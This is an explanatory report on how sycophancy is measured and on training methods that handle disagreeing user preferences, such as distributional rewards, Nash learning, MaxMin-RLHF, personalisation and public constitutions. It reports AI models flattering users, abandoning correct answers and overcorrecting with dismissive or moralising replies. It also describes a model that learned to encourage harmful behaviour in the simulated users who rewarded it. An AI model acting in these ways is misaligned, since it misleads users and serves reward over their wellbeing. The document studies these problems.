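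The wording of a prompt can determine the result of a sycophancy test. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), one model's rate of sycophantic agreement was 93% with casual wording, 5% with neutral wording and 2% with expert wording. A company that tested only the neutral version would have concluded that the problem barely existed. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues against reducing sycophancy to a single score, because two models with the same score may be failing for different reasons, and ranking remedies by that score may put them in the wrong order.

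### Correcting too far

Some models that resist users' mistakes also resist good evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad compared how often models adopted a suggestion when it came from the user and when it came from an apparently reliable source, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a reliable source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
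| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 would do better on an ordinary sycophancy test, but it also ignored reliable sources nearly three-quarters of the time, including when its own answer was wrong. Sonnet 5 accepted almost any suggestion, true or false, from a source that looked reliable.

The researchers found the same trade-off when they tried to make individual models less sycophantic. They told some models not to defer to the user and used steering on others, shifting their activations away from a pattern associated with sycophancy. Models that deferred less to the user usually also deferred less to reliable sources. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 for the leading commercial models and 0.90 for smaller open ones. In open models, they also removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy. This left most other abilities intact but made the models less responsive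 to corrections from reliable sources.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* reports a similar side effect. Steering against sycophancy reduced agreement in general, including with correct statements about difficult facts. Agreement with these statements fell by 30% with neutral wording, where there was hardly any sycophancy to remove, and by 3% with casual wording.

Telling a model not to flatter is easy, but it does not work consistently. *SWAY* (2026) tested an instruction not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence the answer. The instruction reduced sycophancy in some models, had little effect on others and made some worse. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus responded best, but the user's premise still influenced their answers.

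Shapira, Cheng and Orgad think the trade-off arises because deferring to a mistaken user is part of a model's broader tendency to use whatever information a prompt contains. In one experiment, they told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief influenced the answers about equally in both cases, which suggests that the models were not just trying to please the reader. However, training on approval could still have created the tendency, which could then persist even when the user won't see the answer. The finding also concerns factual questions and may not apply to praise or emotional support.

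A useful test has to measure how often a model corrects its wrong answers when challenged, as well as how often it abandons correct ones. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the user then questions every answer. The model abandons 10% of its correct answers and fixes 50% of its wrong ones, so it finishes with 80 − 8 + 10, or 82 correct. A second model with the same starting score abandons only 2% of its correct answers but fixes only 10% of its wrong ones, and finishes with 80.4. A test that counted only abandoned correct answers would favor the second model, even though it finishes with fewer correct answers.

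*Room to Reconsider* (2026) suggests that models can partly avoid this trade-off if they have space to reason. When replies had to be short, measures that reduced sycophancy also reduced self-correction. When models could write longer replies, the two no longer moved together, and doubt from the user led to more self-correction than sycophancy. The paper recommends that tests allow full replies and report how often models correct themselves as well as how often they give in. Many tests, including some of those above, ask for a single letter or a yes or no, so they may exaggerate the conflict between resisting pressure and accepting a correction.

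Overcorrection can also affect a model's tone. Anthropic's audit found that Sonnet 5 gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses (excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones) than Sonnet 4.6. Staff who tried it before release described it as less sycophantic, and as cooler and more reserved in personal conversations. Some outside testers agreed. Anthropic's figures do not show whether the cooler tone made the advice better.

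## How can training take account of people who disagree?

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users want blunt answers and 40% want gentle ones. If the starting model uses each style half the time, training on an ordinary pooled reward at β = 5 makes 88% of its answers blunt. Some proposed alternatives represent the spread of opinion instead of an average, some change the voting rule or protect the group that does worst, and some give each user a separate reward. The table shows what ideal versions of these methods would do.

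| Method | Share of blunt answers | Chance that a random user gets the style she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward at β = 5 | 88% | 58% |
| Several rewards, used in proportion to the votes | 60% | 52% |
| Nash learning without a KL penalty | 100% | 60% |
| Training for the worst-off group | 50% | 50% |
| Personal rewards with perfect knowledge of each user | 60% | 100% |

A model that treats all these users alike can give at most 60% of them the style they want. Doing better requires information about the person asking, or a third style that both groups like.

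### Modelling the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed how hidden context distorts a pooled reward, also propose a way to detect it. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and training fits them to the comparisons with the formula

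P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If blunt answers have a mean of 1, gentle ones have a mean of 0.3, and both have a standard deviation of 2, the formula reproduces the 60/40 split.

The chatbot's behaviour then depends on how its developers use the spread. If they train on the mean, it will still be mostly blunt. They can also train on a low percentile, which penalises answers that some people might strongly dislike. Suppose the chatbot can also give a frank but tactful answer with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. This answer's first percentile is −0.7, compared with −3.7 for the blunt answer and −4.4 for the gentle one, so training on the first percentile would lead the chatbot to give the tactful answer.

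Siththaranjan and colleagues measure hidden context with r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. On the HH-RLHF data, r² was 0.89 for judgments of helpfulness, 0.77 for judgments of harmlessness, and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined figure shows that the method detected the mixture of standards without labels to identify them.

The researchers also tested whether cautious scoring helps with prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. A second version of the method, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores, rated the harmful reply higher 32.1% of the time when it used the average score and 13.4% when it used the first percentile, a more cautious measure. The ordinary pooled model did so 25.1% of the time. The cautious version was about as good as the ordinary model at identifying helpful answers (66.2% compared with 68.2%). The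 researchers scored fixed pairs of replies and did not train a chatbot on these scores.

Distributional preference learning needs no information about who made each comparison, so a company could apply it to the data it already has. But a wide spread may come from a real conflict of values or just from careless clicking, and the method cannot distinguish the two. The formula also treats a person's opinions of the two answers as independent, although somebody who loves blunt answers will often dislike gentle ones.

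### Several rewards that reproduce the vote

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent disagreement with a small set of reward functions, each of which has a weight. The set is "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that prefer A equals the share of people who prefer A. They measure the error as the average of

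(weight of the functions that prefer A − share of people who prefer A)²

In the example, one function with a weight of 0.6 ranks blunt answers higher and another with a weight of 0.4 ranks gentle ones higher, so the error is zero. A single function that always ranks blunt answers higher has an error of (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16.

Developers would train a separate policy on each function. The chatbot could then show both answers, merge them into one, or ask the user which style she prefers and use the matching policy. It could also pick a policy at random in proportion to the weights, which would make 60% of its answers blunt. Halpern and colleagues suggest random selection mainly for creative work, where variety is useful. It is a poor choice for tone because many users would get the wrong style, and the same user might get a different style each time.

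Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of functions is enough for approximate calibration, and that the number needed grows in proportion to 1/error. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt, so they approximate one step by step. They train the first reward model on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining errors, readjusting the weights each time.

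They trained eight reward models in this way on each of four datasets, starting from Llama 3 8B. The datasets ranged from 3,217 to 263,256 pairs, and the judgments in the largest one came from models, not people. Sets of two to four reward models had a lower error than is possible for any single function that always takes one side, and the improvement levelled off at about six. That baseline is fairly easy to beat. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60/40 split as a probability, but it cannot provide two consistent sets of preferences for training two policies. The researchers did not train those policies. They had each reward model rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed.

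The method requires several people to judge the same pair of answers, though it doesn't require knowing who they are. Users of a chat product rarely judge the same pair, because each sees answers to their own question. A company would have to show the same pairs to many people, and the vote shares would still be noisy. With four judges per pair and a true split of 60/40, even a perfectly calibrated set would have an average measured error of 0.06.

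Vote shares also do not show which preferences go together. Suppose 60% of users want blunt answers and 60% want short ones. Perhaps 60% want answers that are both short and blunt, and the other 40% want long, gentle ones. But the votes would be the same if 20% wanted short, blunt answers, 40% wanted long, blunt ones, 40% wanted short, gentle ones, and nobody wanted long, gentle ones. A calibrated set could therefore leave out a combination that 40% of users want, or include one that nobody wants.

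Halpern and colleagues also worry that a set might include a function that reflects extreme views, and show that developers can remove such outliers with a limited loss of calibration. A function counts as an outlier if it disagrees with people much more often than the best possible function. In the example, the gentle function disagrees with 60% of users and the blunt one with 40%, so both would stay. But if a minority of 10% disagreed with everyone else on every comparison, its function would disagree with people nine times as often as the majority's. Most versions of the rule would remove it, whether the minority's views were dangerous or merely unusual.

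### A different voting rule

Nash learning combines the votes in a different way. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two answers and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Training then looks for the policy that does best against its toughest rival:

choose π to maximise the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

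For a single prompt and without a KL penalty, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, a mix of answers that no other mix can beat in a majority comparison.

With only two styles, this is majority rule. Blunt answers beat gentle ones 60% of the time, so the policy is always blunt. The method gives a different kind of result only when no answer beats all the others. Suppose the chatbot can also answer with a joke, and people's preferences form a circle:

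| Comparison | Share who prefer the first style |
|---|---|
| Blunt or gentle | 60% |
| Gentle or joking | 70% |
| Joking or blunt | 55% |

A policy that always used one style would lose to one of the other styles. The maximal lottery gives blunt answers 57% of the time, jokes 29% and gentle answers 14%, and it wins half its comparisons against each style. A Bradley-Terry model would score gentle answers highest, because their average win rate is 55%, compared with 52.5% for blunt answers and 42.5% for jokes. The lottery uses gentle answers least because they do well mainly against jokes. A popular style can therefore get a small share of a maximal lottery, so the shares do not show how many people want each style.

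Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this by training Gemma 2 2B, a small pretrained model, on 2,048 synthetic comparisons of three colours. When the simulated preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, the model named each colour about a third of the time after training with a relative of Nash learning, but settled on one arbitrary colour after RLHF. In the five-voter example, where three people put blue first but the Borda count favours red, the model nearly always answered blue with the Nash-style method and red with RLHF. Removing green changed the answer under RLHF but not under the Nash-style method.

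Munos and colleagues ran a more realistic test, in which models summarised Reddit posts and a large Google model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the summaries. The judge preferred the best version of Nash learning to an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. Other versions ranged from slightly better than the baseline to much worse. The researchers say they did not intend to show that either method is superior, since the two used different kinds of learned model and they had not tuned the settings carefully. The test also relied on a single AI judge, so it can't show whether Nash learning better serves a divided public.

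Munos and colleagues argue that Nash learning is less sensitive to small changes in the population. When preferences form a cycle, a slight change in the number of people of each type can make RLHF switch from one answer to another, while the Nash mix changes gradually. But this advantage disappears when there are only two answers and no penalty. If support for blunt answers fell from 51% to 49%, Nash learning would also switch completely away from them.

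Like distributional preference learning, Nash learning works with anonymous comparisons. Gölz and colleagues showed that it also has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average utility. However, it gives minorities no special protection, and near-duplicate answers can affect its results. Halpern and colleagues note in their 2026 survey of social choice that adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't change how the maximal lottery treats the other answers, but adding a near-copy can, however close the copy is.

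### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, aim to protect minorities directly. They learn a separate reward for each group of people and train one policy to do as well as possible for the group that benefits least:

choose π to maximise the minimum, over all groups, of the group's average reward, minus the KL penalty

Suppose everyone gets one point for an answer in their preferred style and none for an answer in the other. The policy then gives blunt answers half the time, and each group averages 0.5 points. A 99% to 1% split would produce the same result, because the method ignores group size. The method is more attractive when a compromise is available. If a tactful answer were worth 0.7 points to both groups, it would replace the mix, and both would be better off.

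The researchers do not need demographic labels because they use expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between estimating which group's reward best explains the recorded choices and refitting the rewards to those estimates. They also prove that there is a minimum to how poorly a single reward serves a group. This minimum rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the feedback falls.

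In one experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive text and the minority wanted short text. A language model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method did better than existing ones in tests with GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2. The film-review test was easy in one respect, because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so a short, positive review could satisfy both. No single answer could satisfy both groups if one wanted bluntness and the other wanted gentleness.

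The objective also compares the size of one group's reward with another's, which comparison data do not support, so developers have to decide when two groups are equally well off. Suppose the right style is worth one point to users who want blunt answers but only 0.2 points to those who want gentle ones. To equalise the groups' average rewards, the policy would give gentle answers 83% of the time, so most answers would suit the smaller group, which cares less about style. A group that wanted something harmful could also become the worst off, and training would then try to satisfy it unless developers excluded it.

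More detailed feedback would help with some of this. According to Halpern and colleagues, asking each person to choose the best of three answers would reveal more than a single comparison does. The time people take to choose can also indicate how much they care, and a company could record it without asking extra questions.

Training a policy against several rewards also has notable practical limitations, according to *MPO* (2025). The paper treats the method as a weighted combination of rewards in which the weights are always the least favourable ones, and proposes mixing the preferences after training instead.

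### A reward for each user

Personalisation is the only one of these approaches that could give nearly everyone the style they want. A company can't train a separate reward model for every user, because most people leave too little feedback. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains one model for everybody and adds a short list of numbers that describes the user. A network called an encoder estimates these numbers from a few of her past comparisons, and the reward model reads them along with the prompt and the answer. Training maximises

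average log-probability of the user's choices − KL(encoder's estimate ‖ shared prior)

The second term keeps the estimate close to what is typical of all users unless the comparisons justify a difference.

A system might need only a few comparisons to learn which style a user wants. Suppose 60% of users want blunt answers, the rest want gentle ones, and each user picks the style they want 80% of the time. Without any history, the best guess is that a new user wants blunt answers, which is right for 60% of users. Going by a single comparison from each user is right for 80%. If a user picks the gentle answer three times in a row, there is about a 98% chance that they want gentle answers.

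Real users differ in many more ways than this. The researchers tested the method on simulated users, including groups they constructed from existing language data, and reported that it predicted these users' preferences more accurately than a single reward did. Other methods describe each user by a set of weights on shared reward components, such as frankness and warmth, or add a small set of adjustable parameters to a common language model. Halpern and colleagues describe all of these methods as placing users in a shared space with few dimensions, so that the system can learn about each person from a handful of choices.

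These methods require enough judgments from each person and a way to link them. Hearts alone are too rare, so a company would have to ask users for comparisons or infer preferences from what they type. It would also have to store a description of each user's tastes, which could reveal more than the user intended to share.

### Does personalisation increase sycophancy?

A preference for gentle answers can be hard to separate from a preference for agreement. Suppose 30% of users prefer an answer that endorses a certain myth in 80% of comparisons, and everyone else prefers it in 30%. The pooled preference for agreement is then 45%. If the starting model endorses the myth in 30% of its answers, training on the pooled reward at β = 2 reduces that share to 22% for everyone. With personal rewards, the average would rise only to 31%, but the model would endorse the myth in 87% of its answers to the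 people most attracted to it and 7% of its answers to the rest.

Experiments also suggest that giving models stored information about users can make them agree too readily. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that profiles of synthetic users increased inappropriate agreement. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Models tended to agree with users more when they had this context, and short memory profiles were associated with the largest increases, although the effect varied between models. In the training experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the simulated users who rewarded it.

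None of these experiments tested a personal reward learned from a real user's comparisons, so the danger of personal rewards is a reasonable inference that has yet to be measured.

A company could reduce the risk by personalising only some qualities of an answer, such as bluntness, and using one shared reward for accuracy to determine what the answer claims. This separation might not be complete, because training for warmth can reduce accuracy. Halpern and colleagues give echo chambers as one reason to use a few reward functions instead of one per person. With a few policies, a company could at least test each one for sycophancy before release, which it could not do for millions of personal versions.

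### Asking the public for rules

Companies can also ask people what rules a model should follow, instead of inferring this from their choices between answers. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried this in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how about 1,000 US adults helped write a constitution for a language model. The organisers recruited people to reflect the country's mix of ages, genders, incomes and regions. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave and to add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

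Polis sorts voters into groups with similar opinions. The organisers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, kept the remaining ones that had broad support in every group, and rewrote them as principles for training. About half of the ideas in this public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public principles emphasised objectivity and accessibility more than Anthropic's did.

The researchers then trained two otherwise similar models, one on each constitution. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who compared them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. Public input did not seem to make the model less capable. But because people rated the two models similarly, many users might not notice the difference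 between them.

This procedure mostly sets disagreement aside. A statement that the chatbot should be blunt would probably fail, because the group that wants gentle answers would vote against it. "Respect the user's wishes about tone" might pass, but developers would then have to decide how the model learns those wishes. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself made by combining people's preferences, and that somebody still has to use discretion when its principles conflict.

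In 2025, OpenAI instead asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to prompts on which people's values differ. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the written rules it trains its models to follow. In *Collective alignment* (2025), the company reported that participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, it changed some passages and declined to make other changes. The participants' views thus affected the models only indirectly, through changes to the rules.

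### Who decides whom to ask?

In both exercises, the company had the final say. Anthropic and its partner limited participation to one country, wrote the first statements that people saw, and decided how much support a statement needed. OpenAI chose the prompts and could reject the public's answer. A company has good reasons to keep some control, since it is legally responsible for its product and a majority might approve of something dangerous. But participants can't decide a question that nobody asks them, such as whether the chatbot should try to increase the time they spend with it.

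The mathematical methods depend on similar choices. A calibrated set of rewards reproduces the opinions of whoever judged the answers, including any harmful opinions. Max-min training gives every group an equal claim, so whoever defines the groups has a lot of influence. Halpern and colleagues suggest that, on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than a faithful reflection of public opinion. They acknowledge that an answer that seems neutral can contain a hidden bias. Somebody has to decide which issues are too contested and what counts as neutral.

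### What is in use?

The public-input exercises have had a modest but documented influence on products. Anthropic took a principle about respect for disability rights from its public exercise and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, and OpenAI revised the Model Spec that governs its deployed models. Both companies kept most of their existing rules.

AI products commonly personalise answers, but mainly through settings and memory. ChatGPT's style settings, for example, let users ask for blunt or gentle answers. This requires only instructions to a shared model, not a separate reward for each user. It works well for people who know what they want and say so, but the company has to choose a default for everyone else.

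The experiments on calibrated rewards, maximal lotteries and max-min training used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and several relied on synthetic preferences or artificial groups. None was a live test with a product's users. Companies disclose little about their training, so some may already use related methods. A useful trial would randomly assign users to a model trained on pooled preferences or to one of these alternatives, and report results for each group of users as well as the average.
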